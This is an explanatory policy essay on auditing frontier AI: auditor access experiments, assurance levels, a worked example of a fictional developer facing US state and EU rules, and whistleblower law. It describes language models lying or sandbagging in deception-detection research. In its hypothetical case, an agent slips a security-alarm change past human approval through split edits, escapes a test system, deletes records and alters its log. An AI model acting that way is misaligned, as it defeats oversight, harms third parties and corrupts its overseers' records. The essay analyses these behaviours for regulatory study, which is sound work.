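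These results don't refute Casper and colleagues, because the agent often failed to use the evidence it had. For a model that cheated on programming tests, a white-box tool pointed to features related to competitive programming, but the agent kept asking general questions about puzzles and code. A better investigator might get more from the same tool. The best black-box tools also did things that an ordinary chat window doesn't allow, so a law that grants only black-box access should still specify the interface, because a customer account won't be enough.

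### Three tasks for a simulated auditor

An auditor's success also depends on how many questions they can ask and how much computing power they have. Goyal and colleagues varied the depth of access, the number of queries, and the size of the auditor's own model. Their simulated auditor is a small neural network called a probe. The researchers trained it on examples whose right answers they knew, then tested it on new ones. They ran each combination of resources 64 times, with different random choices of data and starting values.

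At the shallowest level of access, the probe receives only the audited model's output. The next level adds the numerical score or word probabilities behind that output. Deeper levels add the model's hidden layers, the stages of calculation between input and output, starting with the layer nearest the output.

In the first task, the probe estimated how differently a model treats two groups:

fairness gap = the difference between the model's average predictions for the two groups

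A hiring tool that selects 40% of men and 30% of women has a gap of 0.10 between its selection rates. The researchers trained 1,650 small classifiers, models that answer yes or no, with a wide range of gaps. They scored the probe by its mean absolute error, the average distance between its estimates and the true gaps.

The number of queries affected the error much more than the level of access did here. With the larger probes, going from four queries to 100 cut the error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. This makes sense because the gap is a property of the outputs, and with four queries, two for each group, each group's observed selection rate can only be 0%, 50% or 100%. To measure the kind of figure New York City requires from hiring tools, an auditor therefore seems to need plenty of data more than access to the model's internals.

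The second task involved a dishonest developer who might, for example, receive one applicant's details from an auditor and return the model's answer for someone else. Using 1,500 other small classifiers, the researchers chose substitute inputs that resembled the original but got the opposite answer with similar confidence. They measured success with AUROC, the probability that the probe scores a randomly chosen manipulated response as more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than a coin toss, and 1 is perfect.

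With only yes-or-no answers, the probe stayed at about 0.5 however many queries it made. The score behind the answer added 0.08 on average, the hidden layer nearest the output another 0.06, and the layer nearest the input 0.05. The middle layer added almost nothing. When the researchers didn't match the substitute's confidence, the score alone allowed near-perfect detection. An auditor thus needs deep access mainly to catch a careful cheat. A still more careful cheat might fake the hidden layers too, though this is harder. The auditor would then need a more sophisticated probe.

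The third task was to detect lies by four language models with 24 to 72 billion parameters (Mistral, Gemma, Llama and Qwen). The researchers used an existing collection of transcripts in which the models judged factual statements, sometimes under an instruction to deceive. For example, Llama wrote that Bishkek, the capital of Kyrgyzstan, was a traditional Kyrgyz dish when told to deceive. The probe received the question and the reply but not the instruction.

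### When more queries can replace deeper access

Goyal and colleagues present their results as level curves, like the contour lines on a map. Each curve joins combinations of resources that give the same level of success. If many queries with shallow access fall on the same curve as few queries with deep access, the auditor can substitute one resource for the other.

The table gives the average AUROC for lie detection with the largest probe. "Shallow" means the reply and its word probabilities, and "deeper" adds the hidden layer nearest the output.

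| Transcripts | Four models, shallow | Four models, deeper | Mistral, shallow | Mistral, deeper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.727 | 0.924 | 0.691 | 0.849 |
| 1,000 | 0.871 | 0.974 | 0.856 | 0.948 |
| 3,000 | 0.904 | 0.981 | 0.883 | 0.961 |

On Mistral, 1,000 transcripts with shallow access (0.856) are about as good as 100 with deeper access (0.849), so an auditor who is refused access to a hidden layer could compensate with ten times as many transcripts. This works only up to a point, since even 3,000 transcripts with shallow access don't get past 0.883. Across the four models, 3,000 transcripts with shallow access (0.904) are worse than 100 with deeper access (0.924). No number of queries was enough when the developer manipulated the yes-or-no answers.

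Access to more than one hidden layer helped little. The layer nearest the output added 0.13 on average, and each additional layer added 0.01 or less. Making the probe 25 times larger added at most 0.035. From the reply alone, a small probe reached 0.91 on Gemma but only 0.78 on Mistral, so an access rule that suited Gemma could give Mistral's auditor too little access.

### Lies of an unfamiliar kind

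The probes were much worse at detecting lies they hadn't been trained on. With full access and 3,000 transcripts, their average AUROC fell from 0.99 to 0.67. In the hardest case, a user said they wanted to build a biological weapon and asked which of four answers was correct, and the model chose a wrong letter. The Llama probe did no better than chance in this case, with an AUROC of 0.49.

Deeper access sometimes made the probe worse at detecting unfamiliar lies. On those wrong letters, the Llama probe's AUROC was 0.57 with word probabilities, before it had access to any hidden layers. But when Qwen falsely denied knowing the answer to a dangerous question, full access raised the probe's AUROC from 0.63 to 0.87. Once the probe had access to hidden layers, training it on more transcripts of the familiar lies also tended to lower its success on unfamiliar ones. The researchers think the probe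 had probably learnt features of the training situation, such as traces of the instruction to deceive, more than features of lying in general.

This result matters most for regulators because an auditor will rarely know in advance how a model might deceive people, so scores on familiar lies are too optimistic. Testing many kinds of deception may be more useful than gaining access to a fifth hidden layer.

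The results are also only a lower bound on what an auditor could achieve with each set of resources, because a cleverer method might do better. They can therefore show that a given amount of access is enough for a task, but not that it is necessary. The classifiers in the first two tasks have only five inputs and three small hidden layers. The third task uses real language models, but on benchmark data and for a single type of audit. Goyal and colleagues didn't let the probe choose each query after seeing the last answer. They also didn't test access to weights, training data or internal documents, so the experiment provides little evidence on Casper and colleagues' case for retraining a model to reveal hidden abilities.

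The probes had an advantage over a real auditor because they were trained on examples with known answers. Roughly half of the replies in the lie task were lies, and a detector's flags are less reliable when lies are rarer. Suppose a detector catches 95% of lies and wrongly flags 5% of honest replies, and one reply in 1,000 is a lie. In 100,000 replies, it would catch 95 of the 100 lies but also flag 4,995 honest replies, so only about 2% of the flagged replies would be lies.

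Goyal and colleagues conclude that rules should specify access, data and computing power together for each purpose of an audit. That seems right, even if their exact numbers won't apply to frontier models. Access to a model's hidden layers would barely help an auditor who had to estimate a fairness gap from only four queries.

### Four levels of assurance

All these experiments test a model that the auditor already has. An auditor of a whole company must also find out whether the company is using that model and whether it has others. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which are based on how much an auditor has checked and how much the auditor has taken on trust.

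| Level | What the auditor takes on trust | What the auditor can examine | Estimated cost | Readiness, as forecast in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: limited | Most of what the company says | Several versions of one system through an interface, with or without filters; a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Feasible |
| 2: moderate | That the samples are representative and the company isn't deceiving them | Some internals of key systems, samples of logs, safety documents, staff | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
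| 3: high | That the monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent | The internals of all models, and any process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4: very high | Only that nobody has found a completely new way to cheat | Everything, including the hardware, with unannounced inspections | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

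Suppose a company claims that none of its models can help with a new kind of cyberattack. At level 1, an auditor tests one chatbot for a few weeks and reports finding no evidence that it can. They wouldn't learn about a more capable model that only staff use. At level 2, the auditor spends months on the audit, reruns some of the company's own tests and interviews staff. They also check that the model they tested is the one on sale. They could discover that the company had reported only its best results, but they couldn't discover a problem in a system outside their sample.

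At level 3, auditors stay for years and compare the company's computing records with its list of models, which could reveal a large training run it hadn't mentioned. At level 4, they assume that the company may have falsified those records. Several independent teams inspect the chips, look for tampering and try to defeat their own monitoring. Brundage and colleagues have level 4 in mind for agreements between rivals such as the United States and China, where neither side would trust the other's claims.

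The proposal recommends level 1 as the minimum for all frontier developers and level 2 as the near-term goal for the most advanced. Even an audit costing several million dollars a year would cost far less than training a leading model, so money isn't the main obstacle to the higher levels. METR has desks at Anthropic, which gives it some of the continuous presence that level 3 requires. But level 3 also requires authority to examine any area of concern, and Anthropic can still withdraw METR's access.

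The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" access, which it says may mean best practice, the state of the art or something more innovative. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* matches these terms to black-box, grey-box and white-box access, which give evaluators progressively more information about the model. It suggests black-box access for a minor update and white-box access when the decision to release a model depends on the result. The paper also treats time as part of access. Two outside evaluators, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute, had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which limited how many queries they could design, run and repeat.

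### What the higher levels still need

The hardest problem at levels 3 and 4 is showing that nothing is missing. An employee can carry a model's weights out of a data centre on a USB stick, and a small change to the settings can turn off a safeguard. Brundage and colleagues suggest rewards for whistleblowers and "compute accounting", which tracks how a company's chips have been used.

Such accounts have to be very complete. If a cluster can perform 10^20 operations per second and its records account for 95% of its use over a year, the missing 5% is about 18 days. At full speed, the cluster could cross the 10^26 threshold in about 12 days. An auditor would need to account for more than 96% of its time to rule out even one such run. Researchers are working on "proof of training", technical evidence that a particular computation produced a particular model, but it isn't ready for frontier models.

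Auditors at these levels also need to know when a system changes. One proposal is a data diode, a device that sends information out of a data centre but blocks incoming commands. It could report that a cluster is still running an audited model rather than training a new one. All of this gives outsiders more information about the company, making the risk of leaks harder to manage.

### Access without leaks

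The lie-detection task suggests a modest way to reduce that risk. For each reply, the probe used a summary of 256 numbers instead of a whole hidden layer. A developer could send auditors such summaries without sharing the weights. But Goyal and colleagues didn't test how much the summaries reveal about the model. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* warns that even word probabilities can reveal details such as a model's size.

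Casper and colleagues describe another arrangement, in which auditors get full access to a mock model and mock data. They use these to write tests, which the developer then runs on the real model. This protects the developer's secrets, but the developer could study the tests or return false results.

A secure enclave could prevent both. It is a protected part of a computer that shields its contents from others, including the machine's operator. The developer loads the model, the auditor loads the tests, and each side gets only the results they agreed to share. According to Brundage and colleagues, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this on Nvidia chips, but as of January 2026 only with small systems that weren't in commercial use. The method needs to become much more efficient before it can handle a frontier model.

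A developer can use a zero-knowledge proof to prove a statement about a secret model without revealing anything else. For example, the developer could prove that its registered model passed a certain test. These proofs still take too much computation to be practical at scale. They also cover only what someone specified beforehand, so they would be little help to an auditor who doesn't yet know what is wrong.

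Companies can already use simpler methods, such as vetting auditors, having them work on company premises, and dividing the most sensitive facts among several people. But if the facts are divided, the auditor who reads the incident logs may not see the training data that explains them. Brundage and colleagues also suggest having an AI model summarise documents that are too sensitive to share. The auditor would then have to trust the summary without seeing the originals. METR's team at OpenAI was able to correct a misleading summary because it had the original transcripts.

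## One developer followed through all the rules

Larkfield, an invented company, has $2 billion in yearly revenue. In January 2028 it starts a training run of 3 × 10^26 operations, and it plans to sell the resulting model in California, New York, Illinois and the EU. This example assumes that Larkfield has signed the EU's Code of Practice and that Congress has not overridden the state laws. In its safety framework, Larkfield promises that no AI agent will change the company's security software without an employee's approval.

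### Before the release

The European Commission learns of the model first. Larkfield must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will cross 10^25 operations, and Larkfield knew this when it reserved the chips. At a steady pace, a 90-day training run would pass that mark after three days.

As a large developer, Larkfield must register with New York and Illinois before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in either state. The form covers its owners, addresses and contacts, but not the model. If Larkfield trains the model in Texas, it can probably wait until the release to register. California doesn't require registration.

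Larkfield can write one framework for all its regulators, because the three states list the same ten subjects. The framework needs enough detail to satisfy New York and a section on harmful manipulation, which the EU's Code covers but the states' definition of catastrophic risk doesn't. The AI Office receives the full text, while state officials read the redacted copy on Larkfield's website, so European officials may know more about a Californian company's safeguards than Californian officials do. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the amended RAISE Act, lets the state's new office consider requiring developers to send it their frameworks. That would help only if the office insisted on unredacted copies.

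In April, outside testers spend three weeks trying to make the model switch off a security alarm. The model succeeds in 6 of 200 attempts by splitting the change into small, harmless-looking edits, and an employee approves each one. Larkfield retrains the model, and all 200 new attempts fail. By the rule of three, the success rate could still be as high as 1.5% per attempt.

### From the release to the audit

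In June Larkfield releases the model with a public report that meets all three states' requirements. Only Illinois requires the risk summaries in a machine-readable format. According to the report, outside testers took part and Larkfield fixed the weaknesses they found. Larkfield also sends the AI Office a much longer model report with random samples from the tests, on the day of release or up to 15 business days later. An official who reads the samples may notice the split edits, which readers of the public summary can't see.

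Every three months, Larkfield sends the three states a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from its internal use of models. If it made no assessment that quarter, it seems to have nothing to send. The states' redaction rules apply to published documents, but Larkfield has little need for them here because it writes the summary and can omit anything as long as the result isn't misleading.

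The Illinois auditor arrives in July and checks whether an employee approved every change that agents made to the security software. The logs show 2,000 changes and 2,000 approvals, so Larkfield has kept its promise, though the typical approval took four seconds. Neither the framework nor any recognised standard defines "approval", so the auditor can rely only on the company's own interpretation.

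The auditor's background may affect whether they mention the four seconds. In *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026), written to advise clients, the law firm Latham & Watkins expects few firms to qualify as auditors at first. Financial auditors may lack expertise in AI safety, and safety researchers may lack experience of formal audits. A safety researcher would probably recognise a four-second approval as a danger sign, but an accountant might be satisfied that no approval was missing.

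Suppose the auditor does mention it, in a report that Larkfield receives on 1 September. Larkfield has until 1 October to publish a redacted copy and send it to Illinois's emergency management agency and attorney general. It can reasonably argue for removing the passage, because attackers could use the knowledge that its staff approve changes without reading them. But removing it would also hide the problem from the state officials, who receive the same redacted copy.

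### The failure in October and the question from Brussels

In October, Larkfield tests a retrained version of the model on software repair. An agent uses split edits to disable an alarm, leaves the test system, and deletes customer records at a freight company in Rotterdam. It then alters its own activity log. The damage comes to $3 million, and nobody is hurt.

Larkfield may not have to tell any of the three states about the event, for the same reasons that OpenAI didn't have to report the Hugging Face break-in to California. Only the clause on deception might apply, if the event demonstrated "materially increased catastrophic risk". Larkfield makes that judgement first, and it files no report because it concludes that the event didn't demonstrate such a risk.

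If the agent had also disabled a crane and injured a dock worker, Larkfield would have had 72 hours to tell New York and Illinois and 15 days to tell California. Officials might not learn much even then, since Illinois requires only the date, the reasons the incident qualifies and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, though New York's office can make rules that require more information after an incident.

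The EU's Code would give Larkfield five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach. Larkfield's lawyers might argue that the retrained version was outside the AI Act because it was still in testing. The freight company complains to the Commission, and in November the AI Office asks how Larkfield controls changes to its security software. The office can ask this even if the Act doesn't cover the retrained version, because the June model is on sale in the EU.

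Larkfield replies that an experienced employee carefully reviews every change. The Commission could fine it up to 3% of its turnover, or $60 million, for that misleading answer. The answer could also break state law, because the bans on false statements about catastrophic risk or compliance with the framework aren't limited to statements made to the state. If each state won the maximum for a first violation, Larkfield would pay $3 million, or 0.15% of its revenue. But the state attorneys general would first have to find out what it told the Commission.

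| Step | Who learns what | Deadline | What Larkfield may withhold | Maximum cost of a false answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | AI Office: that the model is coming | Two weeks after Larkfield knows | Little | $60 million |
| | New York, Illinois: owners and contacts | Before operating in the state | Everything about the model | $1,000 a day in each state |
| Release | Public and states: summaries of risks and tests | Day of release | Trade secrets and security details | $1 million in each state |
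| | AI Office: full model report | Day of release, or 15 business days later | Only what national security law requires | $60 million |
| Each quarter | Three states: summary of internal risks | Every three months, or another schedule | Whatever it leaves out of the summary | $1 million in each state |
| Audit | Auditor: full documents; Illinois and public: redacted report | 30 days after Larkfield gets the report | From officials and public: trade secrets and security details | $1 million in Illinois |
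| Incident with an injury | New York, Illinois; California; AI Office | 72 hours; 15 days; 2 to 15 days | Most details, in the state reports | $1 million in each state, $60 million in the EU |
| EU request | AI Office: whatever it needs to assess compliance | Set in the request | Nothing relevant, but it can ask for secrecy | $60 million |

The state amounts are for a first violation. New York and Illinois can seek up to $3 million for each later one.

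### How the instruments depend on each other

Several of these checks were weaker because the rules didn't define what counted as an approval. With a standard, perhaps a minimum review time or a requirement that reviewers see related edits together, the auditor could have failed Larkfield in August. Instead, the auditor reached a favourable conclusion, which gave officials one less reason to ask questions in September.

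The testers' work also lost much of its value because their findings didn't fully reach other people who could have used them. In April, the testers had shown exactly how an agent could get a dangerous change past a human reviewer. An auditor who knew this would have looked at how employees approved changes, not just whether they did. The Illinois act entitles the auditor to "reasonably necessary" materials, which should include the testers' report, but the auditor has to know to ask for it.

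When the instruments do connect, each makes the next easier to use. The written promise gave the auditor something specific to check. The break-in let the Commission ask specifically about approvals, whereas in May it could only have asked a general question about security and received a general answer. If Larkfield's answer contradicts the auditor's full report, anyone who can read both has most of the evidence needed for a case against the company.

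### If the model had taken less computing power

Suppose Larkfield had trained an equally capable model with 9 × 10^25 operations and had never trained a larger one. Its EU duties would be the same, because the model would still be well above the EU's threshold of 10^25. In the three states, nearly all the duties in the table would disappear, including registration, the framework, the audit and the incident reports. Larkfield's $2 billion in revenue would make no difference, because revenue counts only for frontier developers.

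This could leave out some large companies. In January 2026 the legal research institute LawAI could identify only two frontier developers from public information, OpenAI and xAI, and counted only OpenAI as a large one. Before California passed its law, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) had suggested regulating the large companies that develop the most powerful models instead of regulating individual models. Financial regulators already work this way, because banks change their products faster than legislators can describe them. Carnegie's approach would cover Larkfield on either version of the facts.

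### What an employee can report

In May, before any of this went wrong, a Larkfield engineer in California noticed that colleagues were approving changes in four seconds. An outsider had almost no way to find this out, so the engineer's legal position matters a great deal.

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) protects "covered employees", who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. They may report their company if they have reasonable cause to believe that it has broken the law, or that it poses a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains that California's general labour law also protects any employee who reports a violation.

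Legal protection for reporting the four-second approvals therefore depends on whether they break Larkfield's promise. If they do, any employee can safely report them to the authorities. If they only make an accident more likely, the protection covers only safety staff, and only if the possible accident is big enough. LawAI points out that a risk of 49 deaths would apparently not count. It is also unclear whether "safety staff" includes anyone who works on information security or only a small team. An engineer can't be expected to settle such questions before reporting, and LawAI reasonably fears that many will stay silent.

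The engineer can go to the state attorney general, a federal authority, a manager, or a covered colleague with the power to investigate or correct the problem. Illinois adds its emergency management agency. In both states, a large developer must also run an internal channel for anonymous reports, send monthly updates to the person who reported a problem, and show the reports to its officers and directors every quarter. Officers and directors don't see reports in which they are accused.

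If Larkfield fires a covered employee for a protected report, the employee can sue in California and ask the court for a quick order to stop the retaliation. The employee only has to show that the report probably contributed to the dismissal. Larkfield must then prove, by "clear and convincing evidence", that it would have fired the employee anyway. This helps the employee considerably, since companies can usually find some other reason to dismiss a person. The state can also fine Larkfield for retaliation, but only up to $10,000, which is less than Larkfield's revenue for three minutes.

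Illinois copied the duties but not the remedies. Its act sets no penalty for retaliation and creates no right to sue, so an employee there would have to rely on the state's general Whistleblower Act. The drafters also seem to have cited the wrong section when they exempted employees' reports from public records requests. The exemption refers to Section 30 of the act, which has nothing to do with whistleblowers, instead of Section 20. A court might correct the error, but a nervous engineer won't want to depend on that when making a report.

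New York's RAISE Act has no whistleblower section, but the state's general whistleblower law is broader than California's. According to LawAI, it covers contractors as well as employees, and dangers to even a single person. Connecticut has adopted rules similar to California's, as the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) notes, and its ban on retaliation took effect in October 2026.

The most serious omission in California's law is contractors. The testers who discovered the split edits know more about that weakness than most of Larkfield's staff, but if they work for an outside firm, the law doesn't protect them from retaliation. Legislators removed contractors from the bill late in the process, according to the California State Assembly. San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* lists contractors among the roles and circumstances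 the law leaves out. "Illusion" fairly describes what the law offers contractors, but it is too strong for the law as a whole, which reverses the burden of proof.

A federal draft of June 2026 would have gone further by protecting employees and independent contractors who reported any violation of federal law related to AI, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced the next month, gives whistleblowers no way to report a violation of its rules, an omission that Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* criticizes.

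A dispute at OpenAI shows how hard these cases are to judge from outside. Huo (2026), in *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, reports that three fired safety workers said OpenAI had punished them for being outspoken about safety, while the company said they had mishandled sensitive information. According to the Associated Press, one of them had been told that the problem was how they communicated with METR, the outside evaluator. Whichever account is true, SB 53 would not protect a disclosure to METR, because METR is neither a public authority nor part of the company. Victims and outside researchers have exposed some safety incidents, so Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, slightly overstates the problem when he argues that people outside the labs currently hear of an incident only if the lab chooses to tell them.

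### Who may see whose files

By December 2028 the evidence about Larkfield is in several offices. The AI Office has the full framework, the test samples and the misleading reply. Illinois has a redacted audit report. The auditor saw the approval logs, but Larkfield may have barred it from keeping a copy.

The laws make it hard for regulators to combine this information. California may pass incident reports and covered employees' reports to its legislature and governor, the federal government and "appropriate state agencies". The provision doesn't mention other states, foreign regulators or the quarterly summaries. Illinois names the same recipients but only for incident reports. New York's office may send incident reports and quarterly summaries to "other governmental entities". On a plain reading, New York could warn California about Larkfield, but California's law doesn't clearly allow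 it to warn New York. Under the EU's AI Act, the Commission may share confidential information with regulators outside the EU only if it has a confidentiality agreement with them.

California's legislature justified secrecy by saying that publishing these reports could threaten public safety or compromise the response to an incident. That is a good reason not to tell the public, but a much weaker reason not to tell another regulator who must also keep the reports secret. Every extra copy increases the risk of a leak, though regulators could reduce that risk by letting one another read sensitive files on site, as Illinois lets developers require auditors to do.

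Sharing would also help with the shortage of people who can understand the files, since one specialist may learn more from a summary than three generalists reading it in separate states. California's reports go to an emergency services office and New York's to a financial regulator, and neither has long experience with frontier models. LawAI urges California's emergency services office and attorney general to get specialist help and work closely together. It adds that the emergency services office has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour, and that the attorney general has no clear mandate to act unless someone has broken the law. The AI Office has stronger powers but is also short of evaluators.

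### Accepting another authority's rules

Larkfield files a lot of paperwork relative to what officials learn from it. If it assesses its internal risks every quarter, its four summaries a year result in twelve filings. If an incident injured someone, Larkfield would have to report it to three states and the EU, with different deadlines and partly different contents.

Each of the three state laws lets a developer follow a federal rule instead of the state's own, if the state has designated the federal rule as adequate. In California and New York, this option covers only incident reports. Under section 17 of the Illinois act, a federal rule could replace much more of the state's law, but it must match Illinois on catastrophic risk and independent audits as well as incident reporting. Larkfield would declare which rule it had chosen, and breaking the federal rule would also violate the Illinois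 act.

No existing federal rule comes close to qualifying, because the June 2026 testing scheme is voluntary and requires no audits. Even a federal law copied from the Illinois law might not qualify. Section 17 requires federal audits to cover incident reporting, but the state audit covers only Section 10, which omits it. Illinois should probably correct this mismatch before any company tries to use the clause.

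None of the three clauses accepts EU rules. Under mutual recognition, each authority would accept the other's checks in place of its own. The United States and the EU already do this for many inspections of medicine factories, after assessing each other's inspectors. Incident reports would be the easiest place to start for AI, because an EU report is more detailed than anything the states require. Illinois could accept an EU report as long as it arrived within 72 hours. Recognising each other's audits would be much harder, because Illinois can't sensibly accept a foreign auditor's view of Larkfield's approvals until both sides agree on what counts as an approval.

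### One national rule or several state ones

Besides the paperwork, supporters of a single national rule object that the strictest state in effect sets the rules for customers in the others, because Larkfield sells one model everywhere. Officials in three states may also read the same words differently, and one broken promise can lead to three lawsuits. Scott Peters, a member of Congress from California, praised the FRONTIER Act for offering uniform standards in place of a fifty-state patchwork, according to *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte. A September 2026 Senate draft would also override state AI laws, create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to Stan (2026), *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*.

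State AI laws vary less than the word "patchwork" suggests. Latham & Watkins tells developers that already comply with California and New York law to expect "only modest adjustments" for Illinois, apart from the audit. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds an emerging consensus on published safety frameworks, which also appear in bills in Michigan and Massachusetts. States could still diverge, but so far they have mostly copied one another.

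The states can reply that they acted because Congress had not. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* calls California the "test bed" for governing frontier models while there is no federal action. Later states have already learnt from California's law. New York set a shorter deadline for reporting incidents, and Illinois added an audit. A national rule passed in 2025 might well have included neither. The federal government could still challenge the state laws in court, and Wilson Sonsini considers Illinois's the most exposed because of its audit.

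The companies have a strong case against duplicate filings but a much weaker one against state powers. California, New York and Illinois could agree on a common form and a shared, secure place to send it, so that Larkfield could report once, by the earliest deadline. Each state's attorney general could still sue. The states would have to change their rules on sharing but wouldn't need to wait for Congress.
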